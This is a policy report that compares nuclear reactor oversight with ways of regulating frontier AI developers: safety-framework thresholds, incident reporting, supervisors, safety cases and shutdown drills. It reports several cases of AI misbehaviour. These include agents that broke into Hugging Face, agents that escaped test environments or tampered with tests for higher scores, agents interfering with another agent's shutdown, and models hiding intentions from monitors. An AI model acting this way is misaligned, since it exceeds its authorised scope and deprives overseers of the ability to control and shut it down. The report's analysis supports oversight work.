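A published number lets outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework that August omitted the thresholds. If the draft had promised only to act on "significant" hacking ability, nobody outside xAI could have shown that Grok 4 had reached the limit.

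Comparing companies also requires common definitions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, shows how differently they define the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic's compliance framework uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards and recommends tying every threshold to both severity and likelihood. Two companies' "high" levels could then represent similar risk.

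Numerical indicators also make it possible to set in advance what a company must do. The Future of Life Institute describes paired indicators as tripwires: "when risk indicator X crosses threshold Y, control measure Z must be implemented." It argues that they prevent improvised decisions under pressure, for instance when a test result is bad and a release date is close. A regulator could check whether the company implemented the control measure.

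This last advantage depends on someone other than the company controlling the threshold. The institute's 2026 edition concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The final step in the SaferAI method is such a pause. Precise thresholds would have made it easier to prove that a company had reached the point of pausing, but would not have stopped it from rewriting the pledge.

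### How little of this the companies' frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues tested twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they derived from the SaferAI method. They gave each company one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers divided the criteria between them and assigned initial scores, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

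Companies scored between 5% and 28% on the part of the assessment that covers risk tolerances, KRIs and KCIs. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion in this part would still have scored only 39%, the lowest such score among the study's four areas.

| What the framework should contain | Scores across the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| KRI thresholds in words | Highest 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) |
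| KRI thresholds in numbers | Eight companies at 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Numerical thresholds for security against theft | Ten companies at 0%; Google DeepMind at 50% |
| Reasons to believe that each KRI–KCI pair keeps risk within the tolerance | None above 50%; six at 10% or less |
| Commitment to stop development if protections fall short | Four at 50%; eight at 25% or less |

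OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was one of the few numerical KRIs. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. KRIs more typically used a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful.

These scores call for some caution. SaferAI both wrote the criteria and graded the companies, and it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers describe their criteria as aspirational, so a low score partly reflects a demanding standard. They also assessed only the frameworks, so a company that measures its safeguards every week could get no credit if its framework doesn't mention this. This last limitation matters less for this report, because a regulator can't compare measurements that companies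 don't share.

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar result in its Winter 2025 index, using its own method. It described Anthropic's and OpenAI's indicators as "primarily qualitative", and found no KCIs to match Meta's risk thresholds. xAI was the exception, with two numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK test. Neither limit was tied to a particular threat or triggered a particular safeguard.

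The limit of 1 in 20 could equally count as a KCI, because it applies to how often harmful requests get past the safeguards. It resembles the kind of threshold that Stelling and colleagues said no company had specified. Their example was a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Some of the near-zero scores may therefore depend on how a grader classifies a number. However, xAI uses its own question set, so its result would not be comparable with another company's.

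In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute still found that thresholds were "rarely quantitative". Meta's framework of April 2026 uses benchmark scores to help decide whether a model is high-risk for cyberattacks, but gives no performance thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind had added "alert thresholds", set so that a model reaches them shortly before a dangerous capability level, but these were also qualitative. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not published any. The institute urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

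### Risk scores that outsiders already publish

Developers have not agreed on common measures, but some organizations already apply their own. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in China, runs a public platform that scores models from 15 developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It says that developers' self-assessments are not standardized or independently verified, and that occasional outside evaluations don't track changes over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers results to the third quarter of 2025, reports that the platform's highest Risk Index to date had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

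The platform shows that an outsider can apply the same tests to many companies and publish the trend. By its measures, the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk in all four areas, while Grok's loss-of-control index rose sharply. DeepSeek's and Qwen's results for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose and then fell. In a test of 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60.

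A regulator should read the headline increases carefully, because a highest-to-date figure can never fall, and one reckless release can raise it even if every other developer improves. The index also appears to offset capability with safeguards, since the GPT and Claude models are among the most capable and still received low values. That is reasonable for a public ranking, but a regulator would want to see the two parts separately, because it would ask different questions about a very capable model with strong safeguards than about a weak model with none. A 50% rise in the index also doesn't mean that the chance of a catastrophe rose by 50%. Estimating that chance would require a risk model.

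The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI capabilities for the UK government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models were at apprentice level on cyber tasks in 2023 and completed expert-level tasks in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. These figures are already out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly all major operating systems and browsers by mid-2026.

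### A model's score and a company's conduct

Most of these public scores describe models, whereas reactor indicators mainly describe how a company runs its plant. Scrams become rarer if the operator maintains its equipment better, but a model's Cybench score stays the same if the developer guards the weights more closely or investigates suspicious accounts faster. The nearest equivalent to a Cybench score at a nuclear plant is the reactor's rated power, which affects how much radioactive material an accident could release. The license fixes that rating, and operators don't report it as a measure of performance.

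Capability scores are also poorly suited to quarterly reporting. They change mainly when a company trains or upgrades a model, and companies are trying to raise them. A nuclear plant with too many scrams can return to a Green rating after a better year, but once a developer's best model has passed 60% on Cybench, its later flagship models will almost certainly stay above 60%, and the threshold will no longer be informative.

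The objection is correct about what a capability score measures, but it doesn't show that a regulator can do without one. The NRC can interpret a scram rate without reassessing the reactor's hazard each quarter, because that hazard hardly changes. An AI developer's hazard can change with every model, and the protection needed changes with it. In the theft example, a 4% chance of theft met the limit for the weaker model but exceeded it for the stronger one. A regulator that received only the security figure would have seen 4% in both quarters while the risk doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%.

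Capability scores therefore belong in a quarterly return as the measure of hazard that determines how much protection a company needs, and should not count as evidence of how well the company is run. Under that distinction, fewer of the measures that Campos and colleagues name are operating indicators than their framework might suggest.

| Measure | Type | What it describes | Use in a quarterly return |
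|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | KRI | The model | Sets the protection required |
| Criminals' use of AI models in general | KRI | The outside world | Background that the regulator should collect itself |
| Real-world incidents traced through customer-access logs | KRI | The service in operation | Operating indicator |
| Jailbroken interactions per month | KCI | The service in operation | Operating indicator |
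| Score on a jailbreak test | KCI | The model and its safeguards when tested | Operating indicator if repeated on the live service |
| Security level for model weights | KCI | The company's defenses | Audited rating that rarely changes |
| Share of a network that researchers can reverse-engineer | KCI | The state of research | None yet |

The case for routine reporting is clearest for the monthly jailbreak count and the incident count, because both can worsen when a company becomes careless, even if its model stays the same. Both also depend on what the company detects, so better monitoring could raise them. A jailbreak test partly avoids this problem by using a known set of attacks, but a single pre-release result soon goes out of date as staff adjust the filters and attackers find new methods.

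How often a developer tests its models' capabilities could be an operating indicator, even though the test scores are not. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests at fixed intervals and whenever training compute has grown by a set amount, because new tools and prompting methods can make an existing model more capable. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had committed to both triggers and that Naver had promised a test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this point. A regulator could count overdue tests at every company with a schedule, but it would still need to examine how hard the testers had tried.

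## The case for incident reports, supervisors or audits instead

A count of overdue tests doesn't measure how hard the testers tried, so somebody has to read the test logs and question the staff to find out. Several writers on AI policy would build oversight around that kind of work instead of a quarterly return. Some want investigations of particular events, some want supervisors with wide access to the company, and others want a written safety argument that outsiders check. Each gives numbers a smaller role than the NRC does, though none rejects them outright.

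### Investigating single events

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, argues for investigating incidents. An investigation can explain why an AI system misbehaved, which a count of incidents can't do. Kara's main example is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Even limited, voluntary investigations of such incidents produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, though they left important questions unanswered.

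Suppose two companies each report three unauthorized agent actions in a quarter. One company's agents escaped their test environment because an engineer had misconfigured a firewall. The other company's agents had learned in training that tampering with the test earned a higher score. The firewall may take an afternoon to fix, while the training problem could affect every later model, yet both companies report the same number. The nuclear record also gives this view some support. At Davis-Besse the indicators stayed Green, and the NRC's task force developed its recommendations by studying the event afterwards.

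Kara argues that current rules do not reliably lead to such investigations. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and the EU does not require an independent outside investigation. The brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
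3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of actions to the agents that took them.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and share the lessons across the industry.

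Under this system, a quarterly incident count would be a by-product. A regulator might use it to decide where to send investigators, but would have to be careful about treating a high count as a bad result. If a safe harbor works, companies should report more, and a company that files nine reports may be more honest than one that files two. A response threshold of five incidents would weaken the safe harbor, because it would give a company's lawyers a reason to argue that the fifth event did not qualify.

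Supporters of indicators can reply that investigators see only the events that somebody noticed and reported. Suppose one company's agents exceed their scope 100 times in a quarter and its monitoring system catches 20% of the cases, while at another company it happens 40 times and the monitor catches 90%. The companies report 20 and 36 events, so the first appears to have fewer violations when it actually has more. If both also had to report the share of planted violations that their monitors caught, the regulator could divide 20 by 0.2 and 36 by 0.9 to recover the true totals of 100 and 40. In practice the correction would be rough, because real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones, but without the catch rates the regulator would have no sign that the counts needed correcting.

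Kara's final recommendation would generate a possible indicator, the share of promised fixes that a company has completed on time. The NRC dropped a similar measure because "on time" had no common definition, so an AI regulator would have to define the deadline itself.

### Supervisors who can ask for anything

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that officials should already know a company well when something goes wrong, whereas investigators arrive only afterwards. Wills uses "supervision" to mean strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion about how to act on it. The approach grew out of banking, where supervisors can review internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes.

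For AI, Wills proposes a law that would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then request more information about anything that concerned them and observe internal meetings. At first they might only spread good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

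Wills's longer article behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision of an industry only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, since no government has yet tried a standard set of indicators for AI developers.

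An essay by Michael Bennett goes further and calls for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a permanent team follows each company all year. Bennett mainly objects that companies can learn to satisfy standardized reports while ignoring their purpose. This becomes easier as the questions become more predictable, and it is harder to prepare for a supervisor who can demand any relevant document. Bennett is unsure what makes an industry especially prone to such gaming, or whether AI has those properties, but notes that the financial incentives appear high.

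Bennett's case also rests on timing. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, but Bennett expects the most serious future risks to arise earlier, when companies use their most advanced models internally for AI research. Problems could then develop between scheduled reports. AI also has no agreed measure of safety comparable to core damage frequency in nuclear power or value at risk in finance, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a given period. Bennett concludes that a regulator needs flexibility more than fixed rules.

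*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly a technical measure can stop tracking what models can do. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. The measure was also hard to define. Officials would have had to decide, for example, whether to count the computing power used to generate training data, and whether to count computing power twice when a training run failed and restarted. Companies would have had an incentive to choose the answers that kept them below the threshold.

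Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss which developers a law should cover, not what those developers should report. But a safeguard failure rate would raise similar questions about what to count and give companies a similar incentive. They propose regulating the company, including how it handles secret algorithms and monitors for sabotage by insiders. That fits well with indicators of how a company operates, and less well with a threshold on a model's test score.

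Bennett treats banking as the better model for AI, and bank supervision relies heavily on numbers. Large banks send their supervisors "daily, weekly, monthly, and quarterly reports" with measures of their business lines, risk management and internal controls, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reviewing these reports. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier, so supervising them with teams of the same size would take 45 to 120 people.

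Such a team would treat a quarterly number as a reason to ask questions. If a company's safeguard failure rate doubled, the supervisors might ask who had approved the change that caused it, or try to reproduce the test themselves. If the company's explanation satisfied them, they might take no further action. They could also replace the measure the next quarter, which would make it harder to game but would break the trend that had revealed the doubling. A regulator could avoid some of that loss by keeping a few measures fixed and varying the rest.

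Part of the case against relying on discretion comes from the NRC's history. Its ratings were uneven before 2000, and inspectors at Davis-Besse saw warning signs without recognizing the danger. Wide access gives officials more to notice, but they can overlook a warning in a company they already trust.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when companies can offer them much higher salaries, and that they may act arbitrarily or become a target for hackers. Bennett adds that much of their work is confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell when they had become too lenient. Proposed remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they have supervised. A common set of numbers would be another check. If a company's figures worsened for a year and its supervisors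 took no action, a legislature or an inspector general could ask why.

### Safety cases and the outsiders who check them

A third approach makes the developer responsible for explaining why its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

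A safety case for a training run might claim that the run is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. Three narrower claims could support this: the model rarely tries to leave its test environment, the environment would contain it if it did, and a monitor would detect the attempt in time for staff to stop it. As evidence for the third, the developer could show that the monitor catches 94% of planted violations, but it would also have to explain why it can tolerate missing the other 6%. A quarterly return would include the 94% figure without that explanation.

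OpenAI has moved toward this approach for its own models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

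Some of the practices OpenAI wants in these documents would produce indicators. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. A live monitor should catch a high share of misaligned actions, and an alert system should be able to pause a run automatically. Developers should also keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, which would help the investigators Kara wants. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

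OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Those bodies may be demanding, but they belong to the organization whose argument they judge.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's CEO, calls on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The first step, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), is for each frontier company to give a team of third-party evaluators permanent, employee-like access. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help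 assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators would see much of what Wills's supervisors would see, but a voluntary arrangement gives them no legal power to stop a release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei made the proposal. But according to The Decoder, Amodei had called in an earlier essay for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

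On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate independent AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject being audited at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. Organizations that want a stronger credential can apply to become Independent Verification Organizations.

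California's two new AI laws do not require developers to be audited, although an audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability. An executive order on September 18 moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) that the state cannot expect industry to "grade its own homework". The laws make it harder for a company to hire a friendly auditor, but the audits they cover, like the one in Illinois, assess compliance rather than the level of risk.

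An auditor could check whether the company had followed the counting rule for a quarterly number and whether the result still supported the safety case. If the monitor's catch rate fell from 94% to 80%, the developer would have to revise its argument or suspend the activity it had justified. Supporters of indicators would probably welcome both checks. Campos and colleagues propose paired risk and control thresholds, which are themselves a short safety argument with numbers in it.

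The objection to relying on safety cases alone is that, like the current filings, they would be hard to compare, because each developer chooses which claims to make and what evidence to include. A reader may also find a safety case more convincing simply because it is better written. Requiring a few figures would give every safety case some evidence that the developer had not selected.

### Where the views part

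These approaches could work together, and the NRC already combines indicators with inspections and studies of individual events. Their supporters disagree more about how much a regulator can rely on a number, which depends on the indicator.

Comparing companies requires a measure that means the same thing at each of them. Investigators need such a measure least, because they can describe each event in its own terms. Supervisors who lack one can partly compensate with "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask several companies the same question at once. An incident count can change completely depending on how "incident" is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers incidents in which an AI system harms people's safety or rights, but excludes those in which outsiders compromise the system, so a count on that basis would leave out the theft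 of a model.

The software industry is divided on how soon common definitions are possible. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditor laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes its view that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". A regulator could test a proposed definition at little expense by giving several companies the same agent logs and comparing their counts.

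A second dispute is whether indicators change before harm occurs. The nuclear record contains little evidence of how much warning they gave, and AI may allow less time. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A regulator would receive only two to four quarterly returns in that period. If the forecast is roughly right, developers should probably report the most important figures monthly or weekly, as banks do for some reports.

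Reporting a measure may also change behavior for the worse. OpenAI's training guidelines address a similar problem in models by keeping automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it. A company given lighter oversight for harmless-looking numbers would have a similar incentive to hide problems. The risk is greatest for counts that fall when the company looks less carefully, such as reported near misses, and smaller for a test that an outsider designs and changes without notice.

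Finally, critics doubt that anyone can justify a threshold while researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. That doubt applies to the alternatives too. A supervisor who delays a release has decided that the risk is too high, and a reviewer who accepts a safety case has decided that it is low enough, even if neither writes down a general rule. An AI regulator could follow the NRC and base its first thresholds on the industry's past results, once it had collected comparable figures for a few years. With only a handful of companies, these thresholds would be rough, and they would show which companies were doing worse than their competitors but not whether any of them was safe.

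## Which areas of reactor safety have a counterpart in frontier AI

The NRC's staff derived their indicators from the agency's mission. According to the *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), they first identified the functions that keep the public safe, which became the seven cornerstones. They then decided what to measure for each function and which of those measures a numerical indicator could cover, and left the rest to inspectors. An AI regulator that followed the same steps would be less likely to choose indicators merely because companies already collect the data, but it would first have to establish whether frontier AI has the same functions.

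### What scholars have borrowed and disputed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature concerns arms races, deterrence, treaties and proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation. These works borrow the idea of one outside oversight body, as well as nuclear liability law, incident investigations and "affirmative safety", under which a developer must demonstrate that its risks stay below set limits. Hatz does not mention performance indicators when describing this group.

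Critics of the analogy point out that software is intangible, that AI advances much faster, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

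Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, avoid some of these criticisms by using civilian nuclear power as their model. They compare a reactor meltdown with a takeover by a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, accept the nuclear principle of several layers of defense but advise against copying the industry's specific measures. They prefer cybersecurity as a model because its systems and threats change quickly, as they do in AI.

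These objections are stronger against copying a nuclear institution than against using the cornerstones as a checklist, because a checklist is still usable when some cornerstones have no counterpart in frontier AI.

### The seven pairings

Most of the pairings in this table are original proposals. The last column shows where published work supports one.

| Cornerstone and its function | Nearest AI function | Candidate indicator | Where the match fails | Origin |
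|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events: keep upsets rare | Limiting attempted misuse and agents that leave their assigned scope | Unauthorized agent actions per 1,000 agent tasks | Outsiders decide how often to attempt misuse | Original |
| Mitigating systems: respond to an upset | Filters and monitoring | Safeguard failure rate | One trick can defeat several safeguards | Original; Ee and colleagues support layered defense |
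| Barrier integrity: keep radioactive material in | Containing agents and keeping model weights inside the company | Share of escape tests that containment fails | One copy releases the whole model | Original |
| Emergency preparedness: carry out the emergency plan | Stopping or withdrawing a model | Share of timed drills that meet their target | Stopping a model can cause harm, and others may control the machines | Original |
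| Public radiation safety: limit routine releases | Limiting harm to outsiders from ordinary use | Confirmed cases of harm to third parties | Harm has no common unit | Original |
| Occupational radiation safety: protect workers | None | None | Staff face no comparable exposure | None |
| Physical protection: prevent sabotage and theft | Security against thieves and insiders | Share of staged thefts that staff stop | A thief can copy weights remotely and leave the original | Partly Kierans and colleagues |

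Mitigating systems and physical protection have the closest counterparts in frontier AI. A reactor's emergency generator and an AI model's output filter both have to work after something else has gone wrong. Both depend on the company's maintenance, and a tester can deliberately trigger either one.

A second identical pump makes a reactor safer because the two pumps usually break at different times, but a second copy of the same AI filter adds almost nothing because a request that gets past one will usually get past the other. To avoid such shared failures, nuclear engineers want layers that are independent and different in design, though they do not always achieve this. Ee and colleagues cite Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries at once. An AI developer should report how often harmful requests get past all its safeguards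 together, since multiplying the separate failure rates could greatly overstate the protection.

Physical protection covers outside attackers, insiders and the theft of nuclear material, and a company guarding model weights faces similar threats. The NRC's original indicators for this cornerstone measured whether security equipment was available and how often staff screening failed. A developer could report both with little change. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if poor security made it possible, and they want the same kind of rule for AI companies.

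However, the NRC defines a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. Without an AI equivalent, a company could score well by staging only weak attacks in its security tests. An inventory check could also reveal the theft of a fuel rod but not the theft of a model, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

The two radiation-safety cornerstones are the weakest matches. Worker exposure at a reactor is informative because it can reveal poor control of the same material that threatens the public. Some AI staff may suffer from reading disturbing output, but a regulator would learn little from their distress about the risk of a catastrophe. The closest AI equivalent might be harm to the developer's own systems. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.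 But a regulator would already count that as an unauthorized agent action.

The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists workers' freedom to raise concerns as one of three "cross-cutting" elements that affect every cornerstone, so employees' safety concerns are not an AI counterpart to occupational safety either. An AI regulator would do better to leave the occupational category blank than to invent an indicator just to match the reactor framework.

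The public radiation safety cornerstone covers only routine operation, such as ordinary releases of gas and liquid, so its AI counterpart is the everyday harm that a working product causes rather than catastrophic harm. The visa applications that Anthropic's agent submitted would be a borderline case. Regulators can compare radiation across plants because it has a unit of dose, legal limits and instruments to measure it. Everyday AI harms are harder to compare because there is no common unit for harms as different as defrauding a pensioner and disrupting a government office, and the developer may never hear of either.

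Initiating events in reactors have only a partial counterpart in frontier AI. A developer can make agents leave their scope less often by training them better and giving them fewer permissions, much as a plant operator reduces scrams through maintenance. It has far less control over attempted misuse, which can rise because the product becomes more popular. Attackers also look for weak points, whereas a turbine can fail whether or not the backup pump is working. Attempted misuse is therefore better treated as a measure of exposure to risk.

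The counterpart of barrier integrity is the set of controls that keep an agent inside its test environment and stop it from copying its own weights elsewhere. Theft of the weights by people belongs under physical protection, so that no event is counted twice. Unlike a reactor leak, which releases part of a finite stock of radioactive material, one successful copy of the weights releases the whole model, and the recipient can make as many more copies as they like.

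### Drills for stopping or withdrawing a model

Two of the NRC's emergency indicators measure how well staff perform in drills and how many key staff take part. They give the agency evidence about an emergency plan before anyone needs it.

A comparable AI drill might begin with an outside evaluator announcing that an agent has escaped its test environment and is running on rented servers. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list questions that any shutdown order has to settle, and these could serve as the steps of the drill:

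1. Find where the incident is coming from.
2. Choose the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will stop it.
3. Contact whoever controls that measure.
4. Verify that it worked.

The evaluator would record the time from the announcement to the fourth step. A separate drill could test withdrawal by moving a small share of customers to an earlier model and checking that none of their requests still go to the newer one.

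The right measure depends on the incident. If one customer is misusing a public model, the developer can block that customer's access. An escaped agent may require several measures at once, and a cloud provider or data-center owner may control some of them. The NRC's cornerstone excludes emergency actions outside the plant, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency covers. An AI drill that involved only the developer's staff would have a similar gap, because it could leave out the cloud or data-center staff who would have to carry out some of the measures.

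Stopping an agent may not stop its effects. In an example from Gulf News, an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, so the payment may go through after the agent stops. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted in August 2026 guidance that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

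Other agents could also interfere with a shutdown. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 experiment with 17 models, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The researchers worked in controlled environments, so the figures do not show what would happen in a company's network, but they suggest that a drill with a single cooperative agent would be too easy.

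The same article summarizes Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop*, which examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable way to stop the system in about 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an escaped system's power quickly. Cutting grid power might not stop the system anyway, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed.

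Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes one such proposal, the stalled federal Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to have a rapid shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security use it. Governor Newsom's executive order of September 18 also calls for recommendations on emergency shutoffs, with ongoing independent checks of their effectiveness. Regular drills supervised by an outside evaluator would be one way to do those checks.

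The nuclear comparison is weakest when managers must decide whether to shut a system down. Ee and colleagues note that nuclear defenses rely on the plant's ability to reach a safe state by shutting down, although staff must still cool the fuel afterwards. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that shutting down a widely used AI model could disrupt work around the world. A good result in a shutdown drill would show that staff can stop a model, but it would offer less assurance that managers would give the order while thousands of businesses were relying on it.

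### What the cornerstones leave out

None of the seven cornerstones covers a hazard that grows with each new product. In 2026 the NRC staff concluded that all seven were still valid after 25 years, based on the designs and risks of the reactors now operating. The agency is developing a separate oversight program for advanced reactors. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator would have to review its list of functions far more often, using capability scores to decide whether the list still covered the main dangers.

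The cornerstones also lack a separate category for internal use of models before release. Kierans and colleagues share Bennett's concern about companies using their most advanced models for in-house research. They add that each system may help build the next with less and less human supervision, that these systems could have wider permissions than the version customers receive, and that regulators might not see them at all. The quarterly summaries under the state laws address only part of this problem.

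A simple remedy is to report every operating indicator separately for internal and external use. If agents exceed their scope in 2 of every 1,000 customer tasks and 20 of every 1,000 internal tasks, and internal work makes up 5% of all tasks, the combined rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 per 1,000. That is close to the customer rate, so a regulator who saw only the combined rate would not know that the internal rate is ten times the customer rate.

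Released weights are harder to deal with because other people can run copies of the model that the developer cannot monitor, update or shut down. Every US power reactor has a licensee who must answer to the NRC, but a downloaded model may have thousands of unknown operators. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who find no direct nuclear parallel for this danger. For such models, a developer can report useful figures only up to the day of release. The most important figures would cover the model's capabilities and its test results with safeguards removed, since users can remove those safeguards too.

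### From fault to release

Reactor indicators benefit from a well-understood chain of events. An accident endangers the public only if an initiating event occurs, mitigating systems fail, and the failure breaches several barriers. Physical laws limit how heat and radioactive material can move through the plant. Ee and colleagues add that reactors come in relatively few designs, and that accidents usually progress from a core meltdown to the spread of radioactive material.

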